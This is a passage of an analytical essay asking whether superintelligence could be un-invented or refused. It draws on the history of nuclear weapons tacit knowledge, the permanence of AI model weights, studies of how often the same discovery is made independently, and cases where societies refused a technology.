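Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, supplied a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, asked for 70 people, and officials questioned why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and later said that the documents had not substantially reduced the experimental work. The British had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, but they still could not stop their explosive charges from shrinking unevenly in the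 molds, and they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

However, these figures include the time each country took to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and nobody knows how long designing a weapon alone would have taken. Only Livermore, a second American laboratory founded in 1952, could draw on an existing supply. Its staff also had access to the drawings and data from Los Alamos, yet their first two bombs fizzled, and one left its test tower standing. But they had deliberately tried a new kind of core rather than copying a working design. The first tests in other countries all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge is evidence against a strong version of their view.

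Iraq's nuclear weapons program shows how much of the necessary skill a country can buy in the form of equipment. From the mid-1970s, Iraq bought furnaces, presses for shaping explosives, high-speed cameras and relevant software from Western companies. It still had no bomb in 1991, partly because Israel bombed its reactor in 1981 and partly because it had too few skilled people. Its last known design put so much uranium so close to a chain reaction that a small accident, such as a fall from a desk, might have set it off.

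*The Less Apparent Component*, an article by Dennis in a CIA journal, reviews much of the same history and concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons program but does not stop it. A program without that knowledge fails more often at first and costs more. The evidence supports this conclusion but nothing stronger. Pakistan's experience fits it too, since the country reportedly received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master implosion.

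### What would survive a long break

MacKenzie and Spinardi do not believe that forgetting how to design the bomb would be enough to get rid of it. Even if every designer died without a successor, people would still know that a bomb is possible, and that knowledge is useful on its own. Before 1945, several governments doubted that the bomb was worth the expense. After Hiroshima, the Soviet government turned a modest research project into a national priority. It could also save effort by concentrating on one design, because it knew which designs had worked.

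Related industries would also keep some of the skills in use. Engineers in nuclear power stations handle uranium and plutonium and calculate how neutrons behave in them. Makers of anti-tank weapons know how to shape a blast. A country that had stopped designing nuclear bombs decades earlier could recruit from both industries.

A new program could also aim for a much cruder bomb than earlier programs did. Theodore Taylor, a former designer at Los Alamos, argued in the 1970s that anyone who obtained plutonium could make a crude bomb with two kitchen mixing bowls and plastic explosive kneaded by hand. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, called the idea of a garage bomb a myth, and Taylor later signed a more cautious assessment. Nobody is known to have tried Taylor's method. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that such a shortcut would work, and they concluded that un-inventing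 the bomb would also require controlling plutonium and enriched uranium and changing what governments want.

They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction. After a long break, a government that wanted nuclear weapons again would need so much time and effort to build them that other countries would have a good chance of noticing. This would be an important achievement for a disarmament treaty, but it is less than most people mean by "un-invention".

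### Three physicists with a library

The best-known evidence on the other side is the Nth Country Experiment, which Livermore ran from 1964 to 1967 to test whether a small country could design a bomb without secret information. National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified record. Livermore chose two physicists with recent doctorates, David Pipkorn and David Dobson. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but not classified material. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

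The team could have designed a gun-type uranium bomb much sooner, but they chose a plutonium implosion bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem. After about three person-years of work, they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to make the parts. In April 1967 they gave it a "hypothetical test". Afterwards, James Frank, a senior weapons designer, told them that the bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order of magnitude as that of the Hiroshima bomb.

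In *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), Nautilus draws the usual conclusion that scientific know-how is not what keeps countries from having the bomb. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the experiment supports this. The public version of the official report omits nearly everything about how well the design would have worked. In what remains of their critique, two Livermore scientists wrote that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with the team's figures and that confidence in the predicted yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein's hunch is that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most. The main evidence that it would have done better is Frank's remark, which Dobson recalled decades later.

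If Frank was right that the design was good, that would seriously challenge the idea that only experienced designers can design a bomb, because these three had no experience. But Frank placed them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and did not think just any three physicists could have succeeded.

The experiment also stopped at the point where most of the trouble in the Soviet and British programs began. Nobody cast an explosive lens or machined a piece of plutonium. According to an appendix to the official report, a country would need a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, and several hundred people to run them. So the experiment is fairly good evidence that a society with libraries and good physicists could design a simple bomb again, but no evidence of how long it would take to build one.

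### Fogbank

The United States has made at least one of the few attempts to recreate part of a nuclear weapon after losing the skill to make it. American plants made Fogbank, the code name for a classified material in the W76 submarine-launched missile warhead, in the 1980s and then stopped. When the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76, engineers in Tennessee tried for several years to duplicate it and failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, according to government auditors quoted in 2009 in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*.

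The GAO auditors found that the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008, and that the agency spent $69 million on the problems with Fogbank. The agency denied that it had lost crucial skills. In a reply on the website of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it said that it had solved the problems and that the new material was at least as good as the old. The center blamed bad management, since the auditors had found that the agency had not carried out its plan for this risk.

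Bad management explains why the loss was so expensive, but not why the risk existed in the first place. A rich country with working laboratories lost the ability to make something it had made about twenty years earlier, and then recovered it. Both the loss and the recovery are relevant to un-invention. The recovery would presumably have been much harder if the laboratories had closed too.

How easily people forget a technology also depends on how refined it is. Christopher Ford of the Hudson Institute, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that there are many levels of knowledge about nuclear weapons. Some experts told him that a new workforce that had never built or tested the existing American designs might barely be able to rebuild them quickly and reliably. A bomb like those of 1945 is much easier to build. If governments gave up nuclear weapons for two generations, they might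 lose the ability to build modern warheads but still be able to build a crude bomb.

### Taking a weapons program apart

Governments can also dismantle the organizations that make a technology possible. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) notes that people have to maintain nuclear arsenals by funding laboratories, training recruits, replacing old parts and persuading politicians that the weapons are worth having. A weapons program therefore consists of materials, skills, institutions and shared ideas about what the weapons are for, and it lasts only while people keep these connected.

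Ritchie distinguishes two kinds of decline. In one, a country stops making a technology but keeps everything it would need to start again. In the other, it has destroyed the materials and lost the experts, and what remains no longer works together. A government that wants lasting disarmament should aim for the second, although Ritchie warns that nobody can guarantee the result, because a state determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, will probably manage it.

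The US nuclear weapons program began to decline in this way in the 1990s, although the government had not decided to disarm. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons. Fewer officers saw a career in them, and experienced people left the laboratories. Critics called the decline "erosion by design". The government then stepped in to reverse it. The episode is evidence that a very large technical program can start to deteriorate through neglect, and that a government can repair it if it notices in time.

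Ritchie also considers changes in what people regard as acceptable. Britain has given up chemical warfare although it still knows how to make the weapons, and a British government that wanted to bring it back would first have to overcome enormous public revulsion. Several countries have likewise given up nuclear weapons programs but still know the physics.

### Why weights are harder to lose than bombs

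The comparison with the bomb has an important weakness, because an AI model's weights can be copied exactly and running a copy takes none of the skill that went into training the model. If everyone at OpenAI retired tomorrow, the copies of gpt-oss-120b would work as well as before. Bombs built to the same design, however, always differ slightly, since batches of material vary, parts decay and workers fill gaps in the instructions with their own know-how.

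Published weights are therefore as durable as a textbook, but they can also do the work their makers trained them for as soon as somebody runs them. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe how a society can un-invent a technology when its makers die without successors, but that cannot happen to these models. People could still lose the ability to run them if they stopped making chips and the old ones wore out. Short of that, the weak thesis holds for published weights about as firmly as any claim about a technology can. It also holds for the published methods of AI research, which exist in a great many papers and programs.

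A company could delete the weights of a closed model, as a government can dismantle a bomb. How much capability this would remove from the world depends on how far the best open-weight models are behind the closed ones. Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated from benchmark scores that on December 3 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured only cybersecurity and found a larger gap than Raschka's three months.

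On these estimates, most of what the public could do with the best closed models in the spring of 2026 could no longer be withdrawn by December. Benchmarks do not measure everything that makes a model useful, so open models may be further behind in some abilities. Raschka's comparison also leaves out any stronger models that companies have not released. The weak thesis is least secure for the most recent advances, because people might lose some capabilities for a while if the leading companies destroyed their newest weights and stopped their research.

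The followers have kept up by training new models of their own, so the gap does not guarantee that everyone will have in three to six months what the leaders have today. If a treaty stopped all large training runs, the best open model would not improve and the gap would remain. Like METR's trend, the short gap is evidence only of what happens while companies are free to build.

### The skill of training a new model

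A copy of a model does not enable its owner to build a much better one. The large teams that train new frontier models have to select data, keep many chips working together, and find out why a training run is going wrong. They can learn some of this from papers, but, like the weapon designers at Los Alamos, they learn some of it from colleagues and from their own failed attempts.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument therefore partly applies to training large models. If every company stopped training them and the teams broke up, their successors in forty years would have to relearn part of the craft, even with the old papers and programs. The weak thesis is only partly true of this skill, since people can lose it but could probably recover it.

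Lost AI skills would probably be easier to recover than lost bomb-making skills. An engineer can train a small model on a few chips and learn from the result the same day, while a weapons designer had to wait for a rare and expensive nuclear test. Universities and ordinary software companies would also keep using related methods, much as nuclear power stations preserve some of the knowledge needed to design a bomb. Anyone trying to eliminate these skills would have to restrict these activities too, which would place a heavy burden on people who have no interest in superintelligence.

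Tacit knowledge can also be built into a machine. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine that does it. The same thing may be happening in AI research. METR's estimate that AI accounts for much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that models already do some work that used to depend on experienced researchers. Once an open-weight model can diagnose a failing training run, that part of the skill will remain available even after everyone who had it retires.

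This process is not complete. The bomb designers had very powerful programs but still needed their own judgment, and METR doubted that even Claude Mythos 5.2 could do all AI research without people. So if a long pause in frontier training had begun in 2026, it would still have allowed some human skill to fade. A pause that begins after companies have published models that can do all the research would not have this effect.

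### Refusing to use what exists

People can also abandon a technology they are still able to use. Common Dreams' *Not stuck with nuclear weapons* gives the example of Edward Teller's proposal to melt Arctic ice with hydrogen bombs. People abandoned the idea, although engineers could still look it up today.

The two largest school districts in the United States made a choice of this kind about AI in September 2026. New York City announced a ban on the use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, by students in elementary and middle schools. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students. Education Week reported both decisions in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). Students can still open a chatbot at home, and a teacher may not be able to tell who wrote an essay, so the announcements alone are not evidence that students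 comply.

But neither district had to un-invent anything to act, and a parliament wouldn't have to either to regulate how banks use AI. How well the bans work will depend on supervision and on support from parents and teachers, which the permanence of the weights hardly affects. The weak thesis is about what people can make and do. It doesn't settle what they will allow or whether anyone will train the next model.

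## Whether technologies arrive whoever works on them

The convergence premise is that superintelligence does not depend on any one group. Barnett and colleagues defend a much broader claim, that the "tech tree" is "discovered, not forged". A tech tree is a diagram of which inventions have to come before which others. For example, nobody could make a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. On this view, people will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever they choose now.

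An article in Asterisk magazine describes a database of more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, and explains that inventions always build on something earlier. This dependence rules out some orders of invention, but it doesn't ensure that anyone takes the next step. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old and water clocks are older still, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. Barnett and colleagues therefore need evidence that inventions arrive soon after they become possible. They point out that inventors who have never heard of each other often make the same thing at about the same time, and that civilizations without contact have developed similar technologies.

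### Famous coincidences

Sociologists call it multiple discovery when two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the process that smelters still use to make aluminum. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 such cases in 1922. They suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once people had railways and electric motors.

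Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961, proposing that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that only those with a single discoverer need a special explanation (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Kelly (2010), a writer on technology, argues that if history ran again from the start, people would make the same inventions in a very similar sequence.

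Lists of coincidences cannot support this on their own, because they leave out ideas that only one person had. Ogburn and Thomas's 150 cases would be half of all the important discoveries in the period they searched if people made 300, but only 1% if people made 15,000. Kelly's article *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a study of patent disputes that has the same limitation. In 45% of the disputes, both sides could prove that they had a working model within six months of each other. But a dispute arises only when two parties claim the same invention, so the figure doesn't measure how often that happens.

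### How often two people have the same idea

To find the rate of independent discovery, researchers have to start from a whole set of ideas and count the duplicates. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts.

In the spring of 1966, Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academic mathematicians and scientists whether they had ever been scooped, meaning that someone else had beaten them to a result. About 63% said yes, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If they were halfway through those projects on average, and the risk stayed constant, the chance of being scooped was roughly 2.5% per project.

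Kelly considers scientists' experience of being scooped by far the strongest evidence that simultaneous invention is everywhere. But Hagstrom's two figures are compatible, because someone with a 2.5% risk of being scooped on each project has a 64% chance of being scooped at least once over 40 projects. Most scientists can therefore be scooped at some point even if nearly all their ideas are theirs alone.

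Hill and Stein studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Researchers normally submit each finished model to a shared database, which keeps it confidential until they publish. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had worked on the same or a closely related protein at the same time. This happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

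Painter and colleagues looked for technical words that first appeared in articles on evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011. Of the 3,488 new words that authors used again in later years, 197 (5.6%) had first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this overstates the rate of independent discovery, because the same author may have written several of the papers that introduced a word. He considers 2 to 3% plausible here too.

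Bikard searched for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same parenthesis, a sign that both contain the same idea. The search found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, or about one pair for every 2,700 papers. But it could detect a pair only if both papers had at least five citations and the full text was available for at least three papers citing both. The results are therefore good evidence that multiple discoveries exist, but they don't reliably measure how common they are.

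Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013, American law awarded a patent to the first inventor, even if someone else had applied earlier. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office opened an "interference" to decide between them. It decided 1,329 of these cases from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period, which gives a rate of 0.02%.

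The convergence premise depends on the chance that someone else would eventually find an idea if its discoverer gave up. Clancy estimates this chance from these rates of simultaneous discovery. Suppose a researcher drops a project that would have taken a year, and the chance that someone else publishes the idea is p in each following year. The chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is then (1 − p)²⁰.

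| Yearly chance that someone else publishes the idea | Chance that nobody has after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 3% | 54% |
| 10% | 12% |

The studies of academic papers suggest a 2 to 3% risk of being scooped during a project. If a project takes one year, an abandoned idea is more likely than not to remain unpublished for two decades. If it takes two years, the annual risk is half as large, and the chance that nobody publishes the idea in those two decades rises to between 74 and 82%.

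The calculation assumes that the yearly chance never changes, but it may rise as researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as they move on to other subjects. It also assumes that the data include everyone who would have found the idea, which is doubtful. Kelly quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who dropped a set of questions after noticing that other authors had begun to follow the same line. The data omit any discovery he would have made a year later, so the measured rates are probably too low. The least realistic assumption is that every idea has the same chance of rediscovery.

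### Major inventions

Researchers compete more for results they expect to matter. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein would earn, using only information available before anyone began work on it. Proteins with higher predicted values attracted more teams, and the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy therefore repeats the calculation assuming, for illustration, that an important idea has a 10% chance of being found each year. The chance that nobody finds it within 20 years then falls to 12%.

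Studies of famous inventions support a higher rate. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, concludes from surveys of hundreds of significant technologies that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, measured the rate across a defined list of about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, and looked for other people who had worked on each. For 105 of them (55%), someone else had at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked or seriously tried to build it. For 72 (38%), more than one inventor had succeeded or nearly succeeded. The rates were nearly the same for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions.

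Potter's 38% is not a yearly rate, so it can't be used in Clancy's formula. The broader figure of 55% includes the transistor, which Bell Labs sought to patent in 1948, because Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent in 1926 for a device that he almost certainly could not have built with the materials of the time. Potter also had to judge which inventors were independent. Thomas Hancock, for example, developed a process for vulcanizing rubber only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Potter found no second success or near success for 118 of the 190 inventions, although the first success may have discouraged other people from continuing.

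Even so, the difference from the 0.02% for ordinary patents is far too large for these problems to explain. Clancy concludes that the central advances in science and technology have plenty of backup discoverers, but that the peripheral ones do not. The ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterward, because few people are looking for them. Potter replies that the 190 inventions include some of this kind, such as electrical induction, but admits that this is weak evidence until someone separates these from the rest.

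The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists of discoveries into 1,546 cases and counted how many had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The numbers fitted a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small, independent chance of success. Kelly takes this as evidence that individual discoverers are replaceable. But the same distribution implies that people miss some discoveries. If each possible discovery had one successful discoverer on average, chance alone would leave 37% with none and 26% with two or more.

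*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) challenges the Poisson model with data from over 40 million journal articles. It counts papers as multiple discoveries if each independently displaced the same older paper in later citations. Breakthroughs tended to occur as multiples, as Merton believed, but the number of discoverers had a long-tailed distribution, with a few breakthroughs having far more than most. This test is looser than Hill and Stein's, because two papers can make the same older paper obsolete without containing the same idea. Li, Lin and Wu do agree with Hill and Stein that attention is very uneven.

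### Civilizations and scientists without contact

Barnett and colleagues also cite what the Spanish found when they arrived in Mexico in 1519. The Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for over 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigated fields, cities with rectangular street grids, the concept of zero, currency and a professional army.

Kelly tried to measure this kind of similarity. The archaeologist John Troeng had cataloged 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in East Asia and Australia. People in the Americas made 22 of them as well. Kelly compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region and reported a correlation of 0.93 for the first three regions and 0.85 for all four, where 1 means an identical order. However, the catalog includes only innovations shared by at least three regions, so inventions made in only one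 or two could not lower the correlation. Part of the order is also unavoidable because some inventions require earlier ones, as sewing cloth requires thread.

The wheel is the best-known exception. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but had no carts to use on them. A common explanation is that the region had no suitable draft animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas, in South America, loaded cargo onto llamas but never harnessed them to carts.

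In *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, Crawford (2022) argues that an invention must have a market as well as be technically possible. A handcart saves less labor than an ox cart, so the demand for wheels may have been weaker in Mexico than in Europe. But this defense weakens the claim about the tech tree, because if an invention's use also depends on animals, prices and customs, earlier inventions alone do not determine when it comes into use. By Kelly's dates, the Old World had the wheel for about 4,500 years before the Spanish brought it to the Americas.

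The toys also show that people can have an idea without coming to depend on it. The Technium's *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, another article by Kelly, separates two senses of "inevitable": that somebody will eventually build a working example of a technology, and that the technology will become so widespread that people cannot easily choose to do without it. The video telephone was inevitable, if at all, only in the first sense. AT&T offered the service in New York after the 1964 World's Fair, found no more than about 500 paying customers and canceled it ten years later.

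Wars have separated scientists for shorter periods. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose work Clancy describes, compared the titles of scientific papers before, during and after the First World War. During the war, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The two sides' titles also became less alike each year until the war ended. If scientists simply found whatever came next, both sides should have kept working on similar subjects.

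The Cold War had similar effects on mathematics. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had asked every American who might know about a problem that had gone unsolved for 20 years. When the Iron Curtain fell, it turned out that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Yet Clancy notes that the Soviet results had no obvious effect on the overall quality of American mathematics, perhaps because both sides had already found the most important results.

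Nuclear physics in the Second World War supports that explanation. According to Kelly's article, the historian Spencer Weart found that six teams independently derived the four-factor formula, which physicists use to work out whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. Three teams were American, and the others were French, German and Soviet. All six had read the same published research on fission before secrecy set in, and all knew what they wanted to calculate. The formula did not depend on any one team, but only two teams used it in their experimental work, and one of those built the bomb.

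### Whether evidence could count against the thesis

Drago's most serious charge is that nothing could refute Barnett and colleagues' position. If a society lacks a technology, they can say the society needed more time. If people decide not to develop something, they can say it offered no decisive advantage. Merton's view of science has the same weakness. The historian Brooke reports that when a discovery had only one discoverer, Merton held that others would have made it too if the first had not forestalled them. His theory therefore fits both single and multiple discoveries.

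The charge holds for the claim that every important technology arrives eventually. It is too harsh on the rest of the manifesto, because evidence can contradict claims about order and timing. Barnett and colleagues write that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place. Asterisk's example of the hourglass contradicts this, and so does the LED. Oleg Losev built a working LED in the Soviet Union in 1927, and American companies invented it again in 1962. In a post that the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes, Potter adds that the ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before Charles Townes combined them. Barnett and colleagues could still make the narrower claim that inventions with large and obvious rewards arrive quickly, but that claim rests on their argument from competitive advantage, not on the tech tree.

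Other critics of the manifesto argue that a few moments shape history far more than all the rest. On September 26, 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning of five incoming American missiles and correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have launched a nuclear war. These critics conclude that individuals' decisions affect history too much for anyone to call its direction fixed.

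Petrov's decision in 1983 does not show that, while civilization survives, technology depends on individuals. A nuclear war would certainly have changed the history of technology, perhaps by ending much of it. But Bostrom's completion conjecture applies only if research continues, and Petrov's decision helped to meet that condition. Critics need examples from the history of AI to show that AI depends on decisive moments.

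### What is duplicated in AI

Drago gives three examples of choices that affected AI's development. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and donors who expected no return pledged it a billion dollars. OpenAI later released ChatGPT, which led to the investment boom, although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago believes that choices like these have brought general intelligence decades closer, and notes that experts now expect it far sooner than they did in 2020. But forecasts can also shorten because the earlier ones were wrong, so the change doesn't measure how much difference the choices made.

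Barnett and colleagues see the same history as a case of a technology arriving soon after it became possible. They infer from the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. OpenAI was ready to use the compute, but if donors had not funded it, another company might not have been ready, and nobody knows how long the delay would have been. A single case also cannot establish a rule. The transformer may belong to Clancy's fragile category, since Google's researchers introduced it in 2017 mainly as a better method of machine translation, and few people then would have guessed what it would lead to.

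In December 2026, by contrast, several American and Chinese companies train models of similar ability, and the best open-weight models are only months behind. These companies read the same papers and study each other's products, so they are not independent in the way that Hall and Héroult were, but the convergence premise requires only that the others could continue if one of them stopped. They already have the staff, chips and published methods to do so. Superintelligence may need further ideas, but many well-paid people are looking for them, so the chance that someone else finds any given one is probably much higher than 2 to 3% a year.

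The evidence therefore supports the premise well if companies remain free to compete, but much less well if a restriction applies to all of them. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) called discoveries "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are concentrating on the problem. A law cannot easily remove the knowledge, but it can reduce the number of investigators and their funding. Nearly all the multiple discoveries on the lists come from fields in which people were free to look, so they are weak evidence about fields in which governments tried to stop research.

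Different groups may converge on a general kind of technology without converging on a particular design. Kelly, a firm believer in inevitability, limits it to the general form of a technology and writes in The Technium that "Telephones were inevitable, but the iPhone isn't." Many people would have produced some kind of electric light, but not Edison's lamp with its carbonized bamboo filament. Some kind of highly capable AI may likewise be much more certain to arrive than the kind companies are now building.

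Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, reaches a similar conclusion about technology in general. Existing technologies can be combined in a vast number of ways, people explore these combinations haphazardly, and a technology that gains an early lead by accident tends to keep it. Path dependence is therefore probably strong. But only a small share of the combinations may be useful, and inventors can survey the possibilities better than biological evolution can. Clancy concludes that policy can greatly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, but suspects that the major ones eventually turn up in some form.

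Kelly's article treats Einstein's special theory of relativity as the hardest case for inevitability. It quotes the biographer Walter Isaacson, who thought someone else would have found the theory, but not for at least ten years. Kelly regards ten years as a small exception to the rule, but a delay that long could matter a great deal to people who want time to prepare for superintelligence.

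## Whether societies have refused technologies of great value

The premise of irresistible value is that people who can build superintelligence will always want to, because they expect so much from it. Obsolete describes a common form of this belief, that human-level AI is "just too useful not to build". One way to test the premise is to see whether anyone has turned down other technologies that promised a great deal.

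Barnett and colleagues agree that societies have rejected some valuable technologies. They think restraint is easy when a substitute works about as well and costs little more, and possible when the benefits would take many decades to arrive. But they think nobody can hold back a technology that promises its users "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

The manifesto argues that countries could easily restrict nuclear power because they still had coal, oil, gas and dams. It treats nuclear weapons as the real test, since nothing else comes close to their destructive power, and notes that many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. It does not count human cloning as an exception, on the grounds that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and that people have been able to attempt it for only about a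 generation.

The manifesto also lists three failed attempts to control technology. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press in the 15th and 16th centuries but could not hold back Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted a chip with a back door for officials. That effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, argues that the parallel is close and that open-weight models present the same problem.

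In all three cases, however, the technology already existed and the authorities were trying to keep it from spreading. The cases are good evidence for the weak thesis, but they offer little evidence about superintelligence, because a government trying to prevent it has to stop people from making something for the first time.

### What counts as restraint

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, made an early case against the idea that valuable technologies are unstoppable. Grace's broad notion of slowing down includes a general loss of speed, for example because funding falls, and a shift of effort from risky to safer work. It also includes a halt to some kind of work until people are confident that it is safe, which could last forever if they never are. Biologists imposed such a halt in the 1970s, when they suspended some experiments that combined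 DNA from different organisms and later resumed them under safety rules.

Grace lists technologies that seem to have advanced much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Another is a vaccine against strep A, a common bacterium. American regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

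Grace presents the list as guesses, and many of its entries are delays. These delays show that valuable technologies do not always advance at full speed, but they do not contradict the rule of Barnett and colleagues, who accept that delay is possible.

Grace also argues more generally that economic forces are weaker than people assume, and she suspects that people who think about AI tend to treat any incentive above zero as infinitely strong. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, yet nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. The delay shows that people can fail to pursue an enormous benefit for a decade even when no one opposes it, though it is not an example of restraint, since nobody refused penicillin.

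Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, defines restraint more narrowly in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, delay and abandonment, and says many need much more analysis.

Some possible cases of refusal involved no decision against the technology. English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries, largely because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases are closer to a refusal. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the planning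 stage.

Maas thinks such cases are more common than they appear. People remember the weapons that governments built and the treaties that failed, but weapons that nobody built get little attention and may leave no record. Later readers also tend to misread the records that survive. They assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, because otherwise the government would have raced to build it.

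This bias is real, but others work in the opposite direction. Maas accepts that governments dropped some projects because they were unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and those cases are not evidence of restraint. Secrecy can also hide cheating, just as it hides abandoned plans. Nobody can therefore estimate how often restraint succeeds by counting listed cases.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses the strictest definition. It covers cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but declined because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others. By October 2023 the group had investigated only nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

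Geoengineering is the example with the most money at stake. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, cooling the planet could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Yet opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented most outdoor experiments. Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) reports that a Harvard team shelved a test flight in northern Sweden, which would not have released any particles, after objections from several environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people.

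But a cooler planet would benefit everyone, and no company could charge for it. AI Impacts is uncertain who would have profited in its cases, and it considers this the biggest reason to doubt that they show strong resistance to temptation. The problem is smaller for AI, because a company can sell access to a model.

### Six refusals

The table compares six cases in which governments or scientists refused a technology. The figures for money and lives in the nuclear power row are rough estimates from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

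| Technology | What people expected from it | Who refused, and how | How long by December 2026 | Who broke ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Protection from invasion | Most governments that considered a program, by their own decisions and a 1970 treaty | 58 years in Sweden | Iraq, Libya and North Korea had secret programs while in the treaty |
| Biological weapons | Mass killing at low cost | The United States in 1969, then most countries by treaty | 51 years since the treaty took effect | The Soviet Union, on a huge scale |
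| Human reproductive cloning | Children genetically identical to a chosen person | Many governments by law, and scientists by professional norms | About 30 years since the first cloned sheep | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Heritable gene editing | Children free of inherited diseases | Many governments by law, and scientific societies by public appeals | 8 years since the first known births | One Chinese scientist |
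| Nuclear power | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year for a country | Italy after a 1987 referendum, Germany by a decision in 2011 | 39 years since Italy's vote | Nobody in secret, but other countries kept building |
| Mirror life | Research and long-lasting drugs | 38 scientists, by a public appeal | 2 years | Nobody, as far as is known |

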